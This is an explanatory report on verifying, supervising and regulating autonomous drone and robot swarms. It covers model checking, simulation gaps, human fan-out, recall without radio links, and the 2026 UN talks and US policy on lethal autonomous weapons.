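A model checker is a program that explores every state a model can reach. It either confirms that a property always holds or produces a counterexample, a sequence of steps that breaks it.

In *Symmetry Reduction Enables Model Checking of More Complex Emergent Behaviours*, Antuña, Araiza-Illan and colleagues (2015) checked whether all the robots running a swarm program called Alpha would eventually be connected. Alpha is meant to keep robots within radio range of one another. Each robot drives straight ahead by default. If it loses contact with a neighbour and has too few others left in range, it turns round. When it regains contact, it turns in a random direction.

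With three robots, the property held on grids of 2 by 2, 3 by 3 and 4 by 4 cells but failed on 5 by 5. In one counterexample, all three robots ended up driving south for ever, with one permanently out of range. Anyone who tested only the smaller grids might have concluded that the program always worked.

In an earlier model of Alpha, even three robots on an 8 by 8 grid had about 403 million possible states. Antuña and colleagues cut this to about 3 million by describing every robot's position relative to one of the three, since a group heading north is in the same situation as an identical group heading south. On a 6 by 6 grid, this reduced the checking time from almost ten hours to seven minutes. But a full check of four robots on that grid did not finish within a five-day limit.

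The result also depended on how the researchers translated Alpha into a model. Their new model gave different results from the earlier one, and they could not say whether either was wrong. In both, the robots took turns to move, whereas real robots move at the same time. A counterexample may rely on the same random choices repeating for ever, so it shows that a failure is possible but not how likely it is.

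### Searching for failures in simulation

A simulator can include motors, wind and sensor errors that would overwhelm a model checker, but each run covers only one case. Some testers therefore use a search program that runs many simulations and uses the results to choose cases more likely to fail.

*Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (2026) describes a security test that searched for cases in which false satellite-navigation readings would cause collisions in simulated swarms of 5, 10 and 15 drones. The search succeeded more often when the errors in the readings were larger. It also succeeded more often in larger swarms, because they were denser and left the drones less room to avoid a crash.

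*RSFuzz* (2024), another search program for swarms, found weaknesses in simulation, some of which were then reproduced outside the simulator. Ordinary settings can also cause crashes, without any interference. The LESS Lab, a research group that has built a tool for finding and fixing bad settings, explains that swarm programs have so many adjustable values that the cause of a fault is very hard to trace.

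Because such a search targets conditions likely to cause failures, collisions in half the simulated runs do not mean that half of ordinary flights will end in one. If the search finds no failures, the swarm may be safe, or the search may have missed the dangerous cases.

### Trials with real machines

Physical trials include what a model leaves out, but they are expensive and therefore rare. In *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*, Phillips, Tran and Bradley (2026) surveyed 330 recent papers on robot swarms and found that only 8% included outdoor experiments and only 1% involved outdoor flights with more than three drones.

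The researchers' own trials used eight drones. Every half second, each drone calculated a box containing all the places it might reach in the next four seconds, allowing for errors in its satellite positioning, and sent the box to the others by radio. If a drone found that its box overlapped a neighbour's, it braked and hovered. The researchers then ordered all the drones to the same point. The drones detected all 140 forced collisions, on average 3.2 seconds before they would have happened, and avoided every one.

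The 140 successes in a row are strong evidence for a swarm, but such a run would still be quite likely if the method failed about once in a hundred attempts. The trials also tested only one kind of mistake, a shared order to fly to the same place, with one simple response.

The method depends heavily on radio, and only about 60% of the messages arrived. Phillips and colleagues calculated that if a drone sends five messages, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99%. The calculation assumes that the losses are independent, but if a building or another drone blocks the signal, all five might fail together. Some messages in the later trials also took more than two seconds to arrive, which used up over half of the four-second warning.

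Drones in a swarm without radio could not exchange boxes. Each drone would have to estimate its neighbours' speed and direction from camera images, and would have no box for a neighbour it could not see.

### Why simulated swarms behave differently from real ones

The cloakroom described earlier is based on a study by Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024), *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, in which five robots wandered round an arena 3.7 metres square, looking for small carriers to take to a deposit area. The robots were supposed to stay out of a red zone in front of the fire exit. The team ran 1,000 trials in a simple simulator, ten in a detailed one and five with real robots, each lasting 200 seconds.

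Robots entered the red zone at every level of testing, but the simulations underestimated the problem:

| Average time in a 200-second trial | Detailed simulation | Real robots |
|---|---|---|
| A robot in the red zone | 46 s | 73 s |
| More than one robot in the buffer round it | 11 s | 44 s |
| A single robot in the buffer | 31 s | 80 s |

This is an example of what researchers call the reality gap, the difference between how a system behaves in simulation and in the world. It is a weaker example of emergence, because even one robot wandering at random would eventually enter the red zone. The zone covered about 11% of the floor, and if the five robots had been scattered evenly, at least one would have been inside it for about 91 seconds of each trial.

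Abeywickrama and colleagues attribute the gap to the robots' random movements and to small inaccuracies that build up over a trial. With only five physical trials, they could not tell how much of it was chance. The motion-capture cameras also lost track of robots at times, once for nearly 23 seconds.

Small errors can grow because each movement changes what the robot senses next. *Physical AI* (2026) describes this in robots that learn from demonstrations. An early mistake puts the robot in a situation that no demonstration covered, so its next action is worse. In a swarm, neighbouring robots also respond to the mistake.

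A simulator may also leave out something important. In *Generative adversarial imitation learning for robot swarms* (2026), the real robots had a protective system that the simulator lacked. It slowed them down and made them turn away from each other or stop sooner than expected. This improved their performance in one task and had little effect in two others, where the robots seldom met. Most of the behaviours were still recognisable, but one program meant to spread the robots out made them gather.

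Better simulations can help predict a swarm's behaviour, even if they don't copy every detail of the real robots. *Discovery and Deployment of Emergent Robot Swarm Behaviors via Representation Learning* (2025) describes a simulator whose robots are deliberately less capable than the real ones, so that behaviours that work in simulation are more likely to work in practice. The team used it to find group behaviours, then tried them on eight real robots. *Agent-Based Emulation for Deploying Robot Swarm Behaviors* (2024) recommends using simulations to map which combinations of speed, sensor quality and group size produce a behaviour. Without such a map, experimenters whose swarm fails may add robots when the real cause is that the robots are moving too fast.

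### Assembling the evidence

Assurance is the planned work of showing that a system meets its requirements well enough for people to trust it. International standards for service and industrial robots cover individual robots, but not hazards that arise from the group. *AERoS* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2023) proposes a process to fill this gap, adapted from guidance on machine learning.

The process has six stages. Engineers first decide what the swarm must do safely and where. They then write safety requirements for the whole group and specify the data and test conditions they need. Next they design the rules each robot follows, check the resulting group behaviour against the requirements, and finally test the swarm in realistic conditions. They can return to an earlier stage whenever they find a problem. At each stage, they explain how the evidence supports the safety claim.

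For the cloakroom, one requirement was that fewer than 10% of the robots stand still outside the delivery area at any time. Another was that there be less than one collision a day at over half a metre per second. Others limited how much the swarm's performance could drop if half the robots had motor faults or a tenth lost communication. These limits help with scattered breakdowns, but a common-cause failure could affect every robot.

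Showing that a swarm meets a requirement is much harder than writing the requirement. To be 95% confident that serious collisions happen less than once a day on average, testers would need to run the swarm for about three full days without seeing any. If collisions happened at random once a day on average, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in that time. The five physical cloakroom trials lasted less than 17 minutes in total.

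AERoS had other gaps when it appeared. It lacked a complete worked example for any swarm, and it did not cover robots that learn. The 2024 study applied two of AERoS's requirements to the cloakroom and tested one of them on real robots. No revised version seems to have followed. Military lawyers who review new weapons would need similar evidence about the whole swarm, since tests of a single drone would not provide it.

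### What can be proved about an unpredictable machine

It is fair to object that no complex machine is fully predictable. Nobody can calculate every swirl of air behind an airliner, yet people fly every day. Requiring a forecast of every drone's path would rule out many useful machines and would not necessarily make anyone safer. A search team does not need to know which drone will pass over which tree, as long as none flies over a nearby motorway.

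A comparison with airliners supports more testing of swarms. The makers of airliners don't predict each vibration of the wings, but they prove that the wings can bear certain loads. Airliners also have long service records. Swarms have few such records, so the case for releasing one depends more on the limits that engineers can prove in advance.

Some of these limits are much easier to prove than others. If each drone is certain to stay inside the maize field, so is the swarm, however its members influence one another. Engineers can therefore prove this limit one drone at a time, without examining the 10²⁰ joint states. Collision avoidance is harder to prove because it depends on at least two drones, and keeping the group together depends on all of them.

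| Limit | Can engineers prove it one machine at a time? | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Stay inside an area | Yes | Knowing its own position; enough power to turn back |
| Land after 20 minutes | Yes | A working clock and a safe place to land |
| Avoid other members | No | Detecting neighbours, or receiving their messages, in time |
| Stay together | No | Enough members detecting one another |

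Even a proof for one machine rests on assumptions. Suppose a drone flies towards the edge of the field at 10 metres per second, checks its position every half second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared. It may travel 5 metres before the next check and needs another 10 metres to stop. If its position estimate may be wrong by up to 1.5 metres, it has to start braking when it seems to be 16.5 metres from the edge. If the estimate is actually wrong by 30 metres, the drone can cross the edge even though its program does exactly what the engineers proved it would. Strong wind could also push it across, as happened to many of the drones in Melbourne.

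*Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (2025) discusses similar limits for single robots. For example, a robot working near a railway must stay out of areas in use and needs highly reliable sensors, such as LiDAR, to avoid collisions. The paper recommends considering hardware for nuclear sites that can compensate for software errors.

A few limits hold whatever a drone's cameras show or its neighbours do. A drone with enough battery for 20 minutes at 10 metres per second can travel at most 12 kilometres through the air, though a tailwind of 5 metres per second would carry it 18 kilometres over the ground.

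## Can a person direct or stop a swarm that has no radio link?

A person can direct or stop such a swarm only to a limited extent. People can set limits before launch, and they may be able to signal with a lamp or steer the group through a few of its members. Supervising a large group is difficult even with a working radio link, and without one people cannot count on reaching every machine or finding out whether every machine has stopped.

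### How many robots one person can supervise

Fan-out is an estimate of how many robots one person can operate effectively at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculate it from two quantities. Neglect tolerance is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after its operator turns to something else. Interaction effort is, roughly, how long the operator has to spend on the robot before leaving it again. Then

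fan-out = neglect tolerance / interaction effort + 1

If a search drone can work alone for 50 seconds and each interaction with the operator takes 10, the operator can attend to five other drones before the first needs attention again. The fan-out, the number of drones one operator can handle, is therefore six.

Real operators usually manage fewer. They have to remember what each robot was doing, so interactions take longer as the group grows. If each interaction took 15 seconds instead of 10, the fan-out would fall from six to about four. Extra robots may also have nothing useful to do, or get in each other's way. Operators who don't trust a robot step in before it needs help. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates the time a robot can work alone from the time a person thinks it can, and finds that the two most common fan-out models overestimate fan-out.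 *Multi-human Management of Robotic Swarms* cites research in which people's performance dropped once they controlled more than six or seven objects individually.

A high fan-out is not always worth having either. Olsen and Goodrich point out that an operator can leave a slower robot alone for longer, because it takes longer to get into trouble, but the robot also takes longer to arrive.

An operator can supervise more drones by commanding them in groups, because the 10 seconds are spent on each group instead of each drone. If each instruction goes to 20 drones, and they can work for 50 seconds before they need another, one person can supervise six groups, or 120 drones. This works only while no drone needs individual attention, and a wrong instruction also goes to all 20 drones in a group at once.

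### One commander and a hundred vehicles

The American research agency DARPA tested group commands in its OFFSET programme. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) reports on two commanders in the programme's final exercise, held in a mock town at Fort Campbell in November 2021. Each commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a model of the town, and could not see the drones and ground robots directly. The vehicles reported over a mobile network to a central computer, which passed on the commander's orders, so they were not a swarm in the narrow sense.

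Most of those orders were for groups of vehicles. The commander started each phase of a prepared plan, or picked a building to survey and let the computer choose suitable vehicles nearby. When vehicles blocked one another, the commander could tell them to move a little, stop or come back. On 16 November, one commander deployed 103 different vehicles during a two-hour shift, though some of them were simulated. Two days later, two commanders shared the largest deployment.

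Adams and colleagues estimated the commanders' workload every five seconds, mainly from heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and background noise. Only 377 of 12,181 usable estimates, about 3%, counted as overload. The share was 16% during the 35 minutes when important visitors were watching and the commander was trying to keep as many vehicles moving as possible.

Adams and colleagues answer the question in their title with "Yes!", which is fair for giving orders. But both commanders had helped to develop the system and used it every week. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers estimated visual workload, probably a large part of the total workload, from a model of one person supervising a single aircraft. Coded tags represented people and hazards, and were much easier to recognise than real ones. Other staff changed batteries and watched for danger. The study therefore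 gives little evidence of how well an ordinary operator would notice one vehicle making a mistake.

The commanders found it hardest to deal with vehicles individually. One felt overloaded when he had to pick simulated drones from a list that also included real ones, knowing that a mistake could launch a real drone near the safety crew.

Delays in the link also left the display at least half a minute out of date at times, but the commanders kept giving orders. "We were flying blind," one said. In half a minute, a drone moving at 10 metres per second would be 300 metres from its displayed position. On a windy day, some older drones began falling out of the sky soon after launch, while the display was receiving no reports from the vehicles. A recall needed a link that worked in both directions, so the commander could not order the rest home until the reports resumed. The recall began about six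 minutes after the launch.

### Why it can help to wait

People with a working link are also tempted to use it too soon. In some swarms, an operator who waits before giving a new command gets a better result, an effect researchers call neglect benevolence. *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* formally defines the effect and proves that it exists for a class of linear systems, in which movement depends in simple proportion on the robots' current state and orders.

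A single robot shows how this can happen. Suppose it covers a tenth of the remaining distance to its goal every second, so it slows down as it gets closer. It has just set off for a point 100 metres away when the operator decides to send it to a point 60 metres away on the same line. If the operator changes the order at once, the robot takes 33 seconds to get within 2 metres of the new point. If the operator waits, the robot gets there in nine seconds, because it is still moving fast towards the farther point. The operator then sends the new order to keep it there.

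The members of a swarm also need time to settle after each command. If a new order arrives halfway through a turn, while they are on different headings, it may scatter a group that would have been easy to redirect a few seconds later.

People find it hard to judge the best moment to send a command. *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction* compares people's timing with the best possible timing when a swarm has to change from one shape to another. In *Neglect benevolence in human swarm interaction* (2012), operators directed a simulated search for food over a delayed link, and developed different ways of using the waiting time. Software could work out the timing, but these studies measure efficiency, and a drone that is about to hit someone has to stop immediately, even if that disrupts the rest of the group.

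### Where the human decision ends

Bloomberg's account of an August 2026 demonstration by Auterion, an American maker of drone software, shows how early the last human decision can come. InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026), which retells the account in Ukrainian, describes five small drones rising from a maize field in Maryland with a Cold War tank at the other end. An operator looked at the tank through the lead drone's camera, marked a point on it for each drone, and pressed a single button. The drones, which carried chalk instead of explosives, then flew 200 metres on their own and hit the side of the tank one after another.

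The operator had decided to attack that tank based on how it looked at that moment. If it had moved, the drones would have followed and still hit it, but the reasons for choosing it might no longer have applied. At a plausible speed of 20 metres per second, the drones would need ten seconds to reach it. In that time, the crew might climb out to surrender, or the tank might pull up beside a bus. Software that tracks a point on a tank does not check whether the attack still makes sense. A person with a live picture and a link to the drones might just have time to call them off, but without a link the operator could not stop them.

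In a Swedish demonstration, the last necessary human decision came much earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* describes a single drone running software from the start-up Scaleout Systems. It searched for about 200 seconds, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most important target, flew to it and dropped an explosive. The mission took less than 320 seconds and needed no communication, though a pilot stood by to take over. Amir (2026) reports in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* that people had set the limits beforehand and that the drone relied on a map drawn by a person. A civilian has far more time to enter the area in five minutes than in ten seconds.

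The Swedish drone met the American defence department's definition of autonomous weapons, which Watts quotes in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)* and which matches the one given earlier. A person selected the tank in Maryland, but the definition concerns what a weapon can do, and Auterion's chief executive, Lorenz Meier, says the technology can already carry out the whole process alone. For now, he says, a human commander always checks any target the software chooses. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) describes similar uncertainty about loitering munitions in general. Most manufacturers say a person controls the use of force, while some suggest their products could attack without one.

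### What people can do without a link

Limits on area and time are the most dependable substitute for an order, because they work even if nobody can reach the machine. They still depend on the drone's position estimate, clock and power, and they don't change when circumstances do. If the missing child turns up at home three minutes into a 20-minute search, the drones keep searching for another 17 minutes.

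A shorter time limit would bring the drones back sooner, and the crew could then give them new orders on the ground, but the drones would spend less time searching. If the field is a minute's flight away, returning every five minutes instead of every 20 would raise the share of their time spent travelling from 10% to 40%.

Designers can also add conditions for stopping, such as "land if a person comes within 10 metres". These work only if the designer anticipated the situation and the drone's sensors recognise it. The sensors might mistake a scarecrow for a person and ground the drone, or miss a child under a tree. A drone that normally has a radio link can return home when it loses contact, but a drone built to work without one can't use lost contact as a sign that something is wrong.

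A crew might signal to the drones with light or sound. The drones must be able to see a lamp, and fog, strong sunlight or another drone can hide it. The infrared lamps described earlier also took five and a half seconds to send one command, during which a drone flying at 10 metres per second would travel 55 metres. Sound can pass round some obstacles, but rotor noise may drown it out. An outsider could copy a simple signal of either kind.

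Reversing the signal may be safer, so that the drones work only while they can see a lamp and land soon after they lose sight of it. The crew could stop them by switching off the lamp. Fog would ground the drones unnecessarily instead of hiding an order to stop. However, the drones could work only within sight of the lamp, and somebody with a similar lamp could keep them flying.

The crew could also try to steer the group through a few informed members. They might launch two more drones with a new destination, or keep control of two through optical fibres, and rely on the rest to follow their neighbours, as in the simulations of informed minorities described earlier. This works only if the drones see and respond to one another, and the group may split if the informed drones pull away too quickly. The method can also only change the group's direction. The informed drones could lead the others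 towards a landing site, but could not communicate that the child is safe or that a target is a civilian car.

A mistaken drone can lead its neighbours in the same way. *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, an Economist article in The Straits Times, reports that wing colours set the order in which Russian V2U drones attack. If a drone loses sight of the one ahead, it may move ahead of its turn and draw its followers with it, according to the article. The article presents the purpose of the colours as fact, but it remains unconfirmed.

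### Stopping one machine, stopping all of them, and knowing

With a radio link, an operator can stop drone 6 by sending an order addressed to it. Without one, the crew would have to signal to drone 6 alone, which is difficult if its neighbours can see the same lamp and respond to the same code. The crew could also catch the drone or knock it down, if they can reach it.

Stopping every drone is harder, because one miss is enough to fail. Suppose each drone has a 95% chance of noticing the signal, independently of the others. The chance that all of them notice is

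0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% for ten drones

0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.6% for a hundred

Sending the signal twice would raise the figure for a hundred drones to about 78%, if the misses were purely random. But a drone behind a wood or with a broken camera would miss both signals.

The designers also have to decide what "stop" should mean, because stopping can be dangerous, as the pilot of the Orlando drone show feared. A drone that switches off its motors, for example, falls on whatever is below.

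The crew needs information from the machines to know that every one has stopped, and this information is hard to interpret even with a radio link. On the day of the OFFSET visit, the commander's longest spell of overload lasted more than three and a half minutes, as the commander tried to work out how many vehicles were still active and how many needed new batteries.

Without a link, the drones send no reports, so if nine of the ten search drones come back, the crew cannot tell whether the tenth has landed in a ditch or is still flying. After 20 minutes its battery must be flat, unless it landed earlier and saved some charge. An armed drone would still be dangerous with a flat battery if its explosive had not gone off.

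### What a link makes possible, and what it exposes

A test in June 2026 is a strong argument for keeping the link. It was part of Swarm Forge, a Pentagon competition in which Auterion and other companies are developing autonomous swarms. According to InternetUA, the drones had to tell military vehicles from civilian ones. Some proposed attacking civilian white Chevrolet pick-ups parked outside the permitted area, but human commanders refused. A defence official thought the software had fallen back on earlier training, in which it had learned to identify white Toyota pick-ups in a desert.

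If those drones had been armed and flying without a link, nobody could have refused. A boundary that the drones had to obey would have protected these pick-ups only because they were outside it.

An opponent can attack a radio link, which is the argument against having one. Jamming could block a commander's refusal when it was needed, and a hijacker could send their own orders. A machine with no receiver can't be jammed or hijacked by radio. A link also helps only if the person using it has good information and enough time, which the Patriot crews did not have.

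If a machine has a radio link, its designers must decide what it does when the link fails. An opponent with a jammer can end the mission if the machine is set to go home, or remove human supervision if it is set to carry on. Designers could also let it finish what a person has already approved and start nothing new. The Straits Times describes a Ukrainian system, Pasika, whose drones fly to an area and circle there until an operator assigns targets by radio. If jamming blocked those orders and the drones kept circling, they would attack nothing. A rescue service would accept having its drones wait like this more readily than an army would.

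Another compromise is a receiver that accepts only an order to stop. A digital signature would make the order hard to forge, and anyone who stole the key could stop the swarm but not redirect it. The machines would not have to transmit, so the receiver would not reveal their positions. But jamming could block the order, and the crew would get no confirmation that it had arrived.

A swarm could also connect only occasionally. In another Scaleout test, engineers disconnected a computer in a laboratory. It kept analysing images, stored what it detected, and sent its reports in order of priority when the connection returned. On a drone, this could help people prevent a mistake from being repeated on the next flight, but it would come too late to prevent the first one.

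The crew should keep the radio for the search in the maize field, where nobody is jamming it. An armed force that faces constant jamming has a reason to do without radio, but the people near a wrongly chosen target would suffer most of the harm.

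## What do law and regulation require of autonomous swarms?

The law of war applies to armed swarms as to any other weapon, and it places duties on the people who plan and order an attack. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, and in November 2026 governments again failed to agree to negotiate one. Civilian swarms face more detailed rules. American and European aviation law generally requires a pilot who can intervene and a radio signal that identifies each drone, so a swarm with no radio at all could not normally fly legally.

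### What an attacker has to know

An explainer by the Turkish outlet Anews lists three duties under international humanitarian law, which limits how wars are fought. Attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians, and take feasible precautions to protect them. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, sets out these duties in detail. The United States and Turkey have not joined it, but most lawyers think the basic duties bind every state.

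Each duty requires someone to know something about the place, time and likely effects of an attack. Anews points out that the user of an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when or where.

Suppose a commander sends six armed drones without radio to attack military lorries. They are allowed to search an area of 4 square kilometres for 30 minutes, and nobody can call them back. The area contains three military lorries, one of them parked beside a house.

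Distinction means attacking only combatants and military objectives. A commander who fires a missile at one lorry has to know what will be at that spot when the missile lands, but the commander of the six drones has to know about everything in the area that the drones might take for an army lorry at any time in the half hour. That may be possible in a desert that only one army uses, but it is much harder near a village where a baker delivers bread in a lorry of the same model. The commander also cannot treat the whole village as the target, because the protocol forbids bombarding clearly separate military objectives in a populated area as if they were one.

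Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. The commander makes this comparison before launch, so it depends on how many drones are likely to attack each lorry. For example, it may be proportionate for two drones to explode beside the house but not for six.

If each drone chose a lorry independently and at random, there would be a 12% chance of an even split of two each, and a 32% chance that three or more would attack the lorry beside the house. Drones that respond to one another might spread out more evenly, or they might all follow the first one. A cautious commander could assume that all six will attack beside the house, and launch only if that would still be proportionate. This avoids having to predict how the swarm will divide, but it would rule out some attacks that would have turned out to be lawful.

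The duty of precaution is the hardest to reconcile with a swarm that cannot be recalled. An attacker must do what is feasible to verify targets and choose weapons that reduce harm to civilians, and must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or that the harm would be excessive. If a bus stops beside one of the lorries after ten minutes, the commander will not find out and could not call off the attack, and a drone that sees the bus cannot warn the others.

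This does not make every such attack illegal, since armies lawfully use artillery shells, which nobody can recall either. But a shell usually lands within a minute or two, on a point that somebody chose, while the commander's judgement about the drones has to stay valid for half an hour across the whole area. The duty to take precautions also covers the choice of weapon, so a commander who could have used drones with a working link would find it harder to justify sending drones without one.

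The commander has to know less if the drones search a smaller area for less time. One square kilometre for five minutes, for example, is a quarter of the area and a sixth of the time. These limits help only if the drones keep to them, which depends on the position estimates and clocks described earlier.

### What the experts agreed in September 2026

Governments discuss new rules for autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts held 30 days of formal meetings on the "elements of an instrument" described in its mandate. The group adopted its final report by consensus on the night of 4 to 5 September.

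Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, summarised the report a few days later at a meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, an automatic and unofficial transcript. The report describes what a lethal autonomous weapon system is, affirms that humanitarian law applies to it, and requires control and human judgement to ensure that attacks comply with that law. Its measures to reduce risk depend on people being able to understand a weapon's anticipated effects.

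The group based its description on what a weapon can do rather than what it was designed for, as In den Bosch explained on the last day of the talks, in another United Nations transcript. The description covers a weapon that chooses for itself within a class of targets, such as tanks. The position is different if the people planning the attack have themselves picked out a specific group of targets, such as one particular formation.

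By that explanation, the Swedish drone described earlier would be covered. Auterion's drones might be too, even though an operator chose the tank they hit.

In the last days of the talks, the text lost its references to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text. France's delegate said it also lacked, among other things, the technical characteristics of tests and limits on how far a weapon may change its own mission parameters.

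The loss of the requirement for predictability and reliability matters particularly for swarms, because having to show that a weapon is reliable might have forced armies to test whole groups as well as single drones. People must still be able to understand a weapon's anticipated effects, but this requirement leaves more room for argument about how much testing is enough.

### No separate rules for swarms

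The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the experts' draft as of December 2025, does not mention swarms, and neither does In den Bosch's summary of the September report. Both address autonomy and human control, whether a weapon works alone or in a group.

The draft describes an autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated combination" of one or more weapons and technological components. A swarm that shares data over a mesh network could well be one system under that wording. It is less clear whether six drones that only watch one another are "functionally integrated" or are six separate systems.

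The draft proposed restricting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks that a system may carry out by itself. The effect of these limits would depend on whether each drone or the whole swarm counts as a system. Under a limit of one attack per system, six drones could make six attacks if each counted separately, but only one if the swarm counted as a whole. Drones that cannot exchange messages could hardly keep to a limit on the whole swarm, because a drone on the far side of a wood could not tell that another had already attacked.

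The draft's proposed rule on stopping a weapon was less strict. It called for people to be able to deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" for the weapon to contain a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. The second option needs no radio, so a timer might have been enough.

The states had not given final agreement to the December draft, which differs from the September report. But the draft shows that negotiators could write sensible limits for autonomous weapons without settling what those limits mean for a group of weapons.

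### Two more years of talks

The Seventh Review Conference of the convention met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. Beforehand, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations on binding rules. Their proposal failed, and WAMC's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the conference agreed instead to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028.

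The experts will meet again in 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument on how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons. In 2028 they are to recommend its legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol. The conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, said the work would clarify which weapons the states can prohibit and which they can only regulate. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate".

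The new mandate's wording is a little stronger than that of five years earlier. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) reports that the previous review conference agreed to ten days of talks in 2022 to "consider proposals and elaborate" possible measures. The new mandate requires the experts to produce a document by a deadline, but the document need not be binding.

The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”. Rusia a blocat la ONU tratatul*, a Romanian summary of the Guardian's reporting, says that more than 100 states wanted new law and that Russia led the opposition, stalling from the first day. The Greek outlet Infocom adds that some formal meetings were cancelled because of Russian objections over procedure. Diplomats told the Guardian that the American delegation had looked for a compromise, although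 it was also reluctant to accept a binding treaty.

States can also act by majority in the UN General Assembly. In October 2026 its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. Anews reports that 163 states supported it. Such resolutions are not binding, but no single country can veto them. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots has named the General Assembly as a possible place to negotiate.

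Supporters of that route point to the treaties against landmines and cluster munitions, which states negotiated outside the convention. Russia and the United States joined neither. A separate treaty on autonomous weapons could probably set stronger rules sooner, but it might not cover the armies most likely to use swarms. South Africa wants a binding treaty but warned in September against moving the talks, because it thinks rival forums would deepen the divisions.

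### Why governments disagree

Austria's main argument for a treaty is that without one, each country will interpret the law in its own way. Its delegate also said that technology leaves no more time for general discussion, and that more talks without a mandate to negotiate would not settle the remaining disputes. Panama questioned whether the expert group was worth keeping if it only repeated the debates of the past decade.

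Russia replies that humanitarian law already applies fully to weapons that use AI. Its delegate said that he saw no convincing argument for further restrictions and that autonomous weapons could even reduce harm. Russia accepts that people must control these weapons but wants each state to decide how.

The first part of that argument is correct, since nearly everyone agrees that the law applies, but not on what it requires in practice. The commander of the six drones must take precautions, yet existing law does not specify whether half an hour without contact is too long. If each state decides for itself, Russia could call a flight plan loaded before launch "human control", while Austria might insist on somebody watching.

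The United States argued in September for more time. It wanted the group to work out how existing rules apply and when a modified weapon needs a new legal review. It also proposed specialist subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice, so that the discussion keeps up with the technology. These questions do need answers, since a swarm whose software changes every few weeks might need a new review each time. But the group can answer them without delaying the decision on whether the result will be binding. Austria made the same point about the disputes in general.

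Among other states, India says that countries face different security threats, and it fears that new rules could stigmatise useful technology. Turkey accepted the September report on the understanding that "control" does not mean constant, direct control in every phase of an attack. If enough states interpret "control" this way, a swarm without radio could satisfy the requirement.

Some European countries' positions are unclear. Antena 3 lists France among the states that opposed new binding law in November, but in September the French delegate had said the next mandate could be for negotiations. Both may be true, since states can negotiate an instrument that isn't binding. Ukraine, which has more experience of these weapons than almost any other country, was among those open to a new protocol.

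The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants binding rules because it doubts that users can predict and limit the effects of many autonomous weapons. It would prohibit unpredictable ones. In a working paper for the September talks, the ICRC (2026) also recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and allowing the rest to attack only "military objectives by nature", such as tanks. A civilian car that soldiers have borrowed is a military objective only because of how they use it, and a drone's sensors can rarely detect that from above.

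Those rules would make the commander's task much easier, because the drones could search only for objects that civilians do not own. They would also stop armies from using autonomous weapons against most of the vehicles that soldiers travel in, which helps explain the resistance to the rules.

Stop Killer Robots similarly calls for a ban on weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), the campaign and two human rights organisations also warn of algorithmic bias and a lack of accountability for unlawful killings. They argue that rules will be harder to agree on once armies rely on these weapons. The spread in Ukraine of drones that find their own targets supports this last point.

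### What American policy requires

American policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons. The main document is the defence department's Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. The January 2023 version requires that weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Somebody may exercise that judgement when deciding where, when and against what to launch the weapon, so a person does not have to approve each attack.

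Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development begins and again before the armed forces receive them. The directive exempts some types, such as supervised systems that defend a base against sudden attacks, and the deputy secretary of defence can waive the reviews in urgent cases.

One provision that bears directly on swarms without radio requires a weapon to complete its attacks within a period and an area that match the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must break off or obtain further instructions from an operator. A swarm with no link could not receive instructions, so its designers would have to make it recognise when it had reached those limits and break off.

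The department can change or withdraw the directive without the consent of Congress, though it must notify Congress of any change within 30 days. In January 2026 the department adopted a strategy that pressed for faster use of AI and launched Swarm Forge, the programme in which commanders refused to let drones attack white pick-ups. The commanders could refuse because they had a link to the drones, which the 2023 directive would not necessarily have required.

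### Could a swarm be a weapon of mass destruction?

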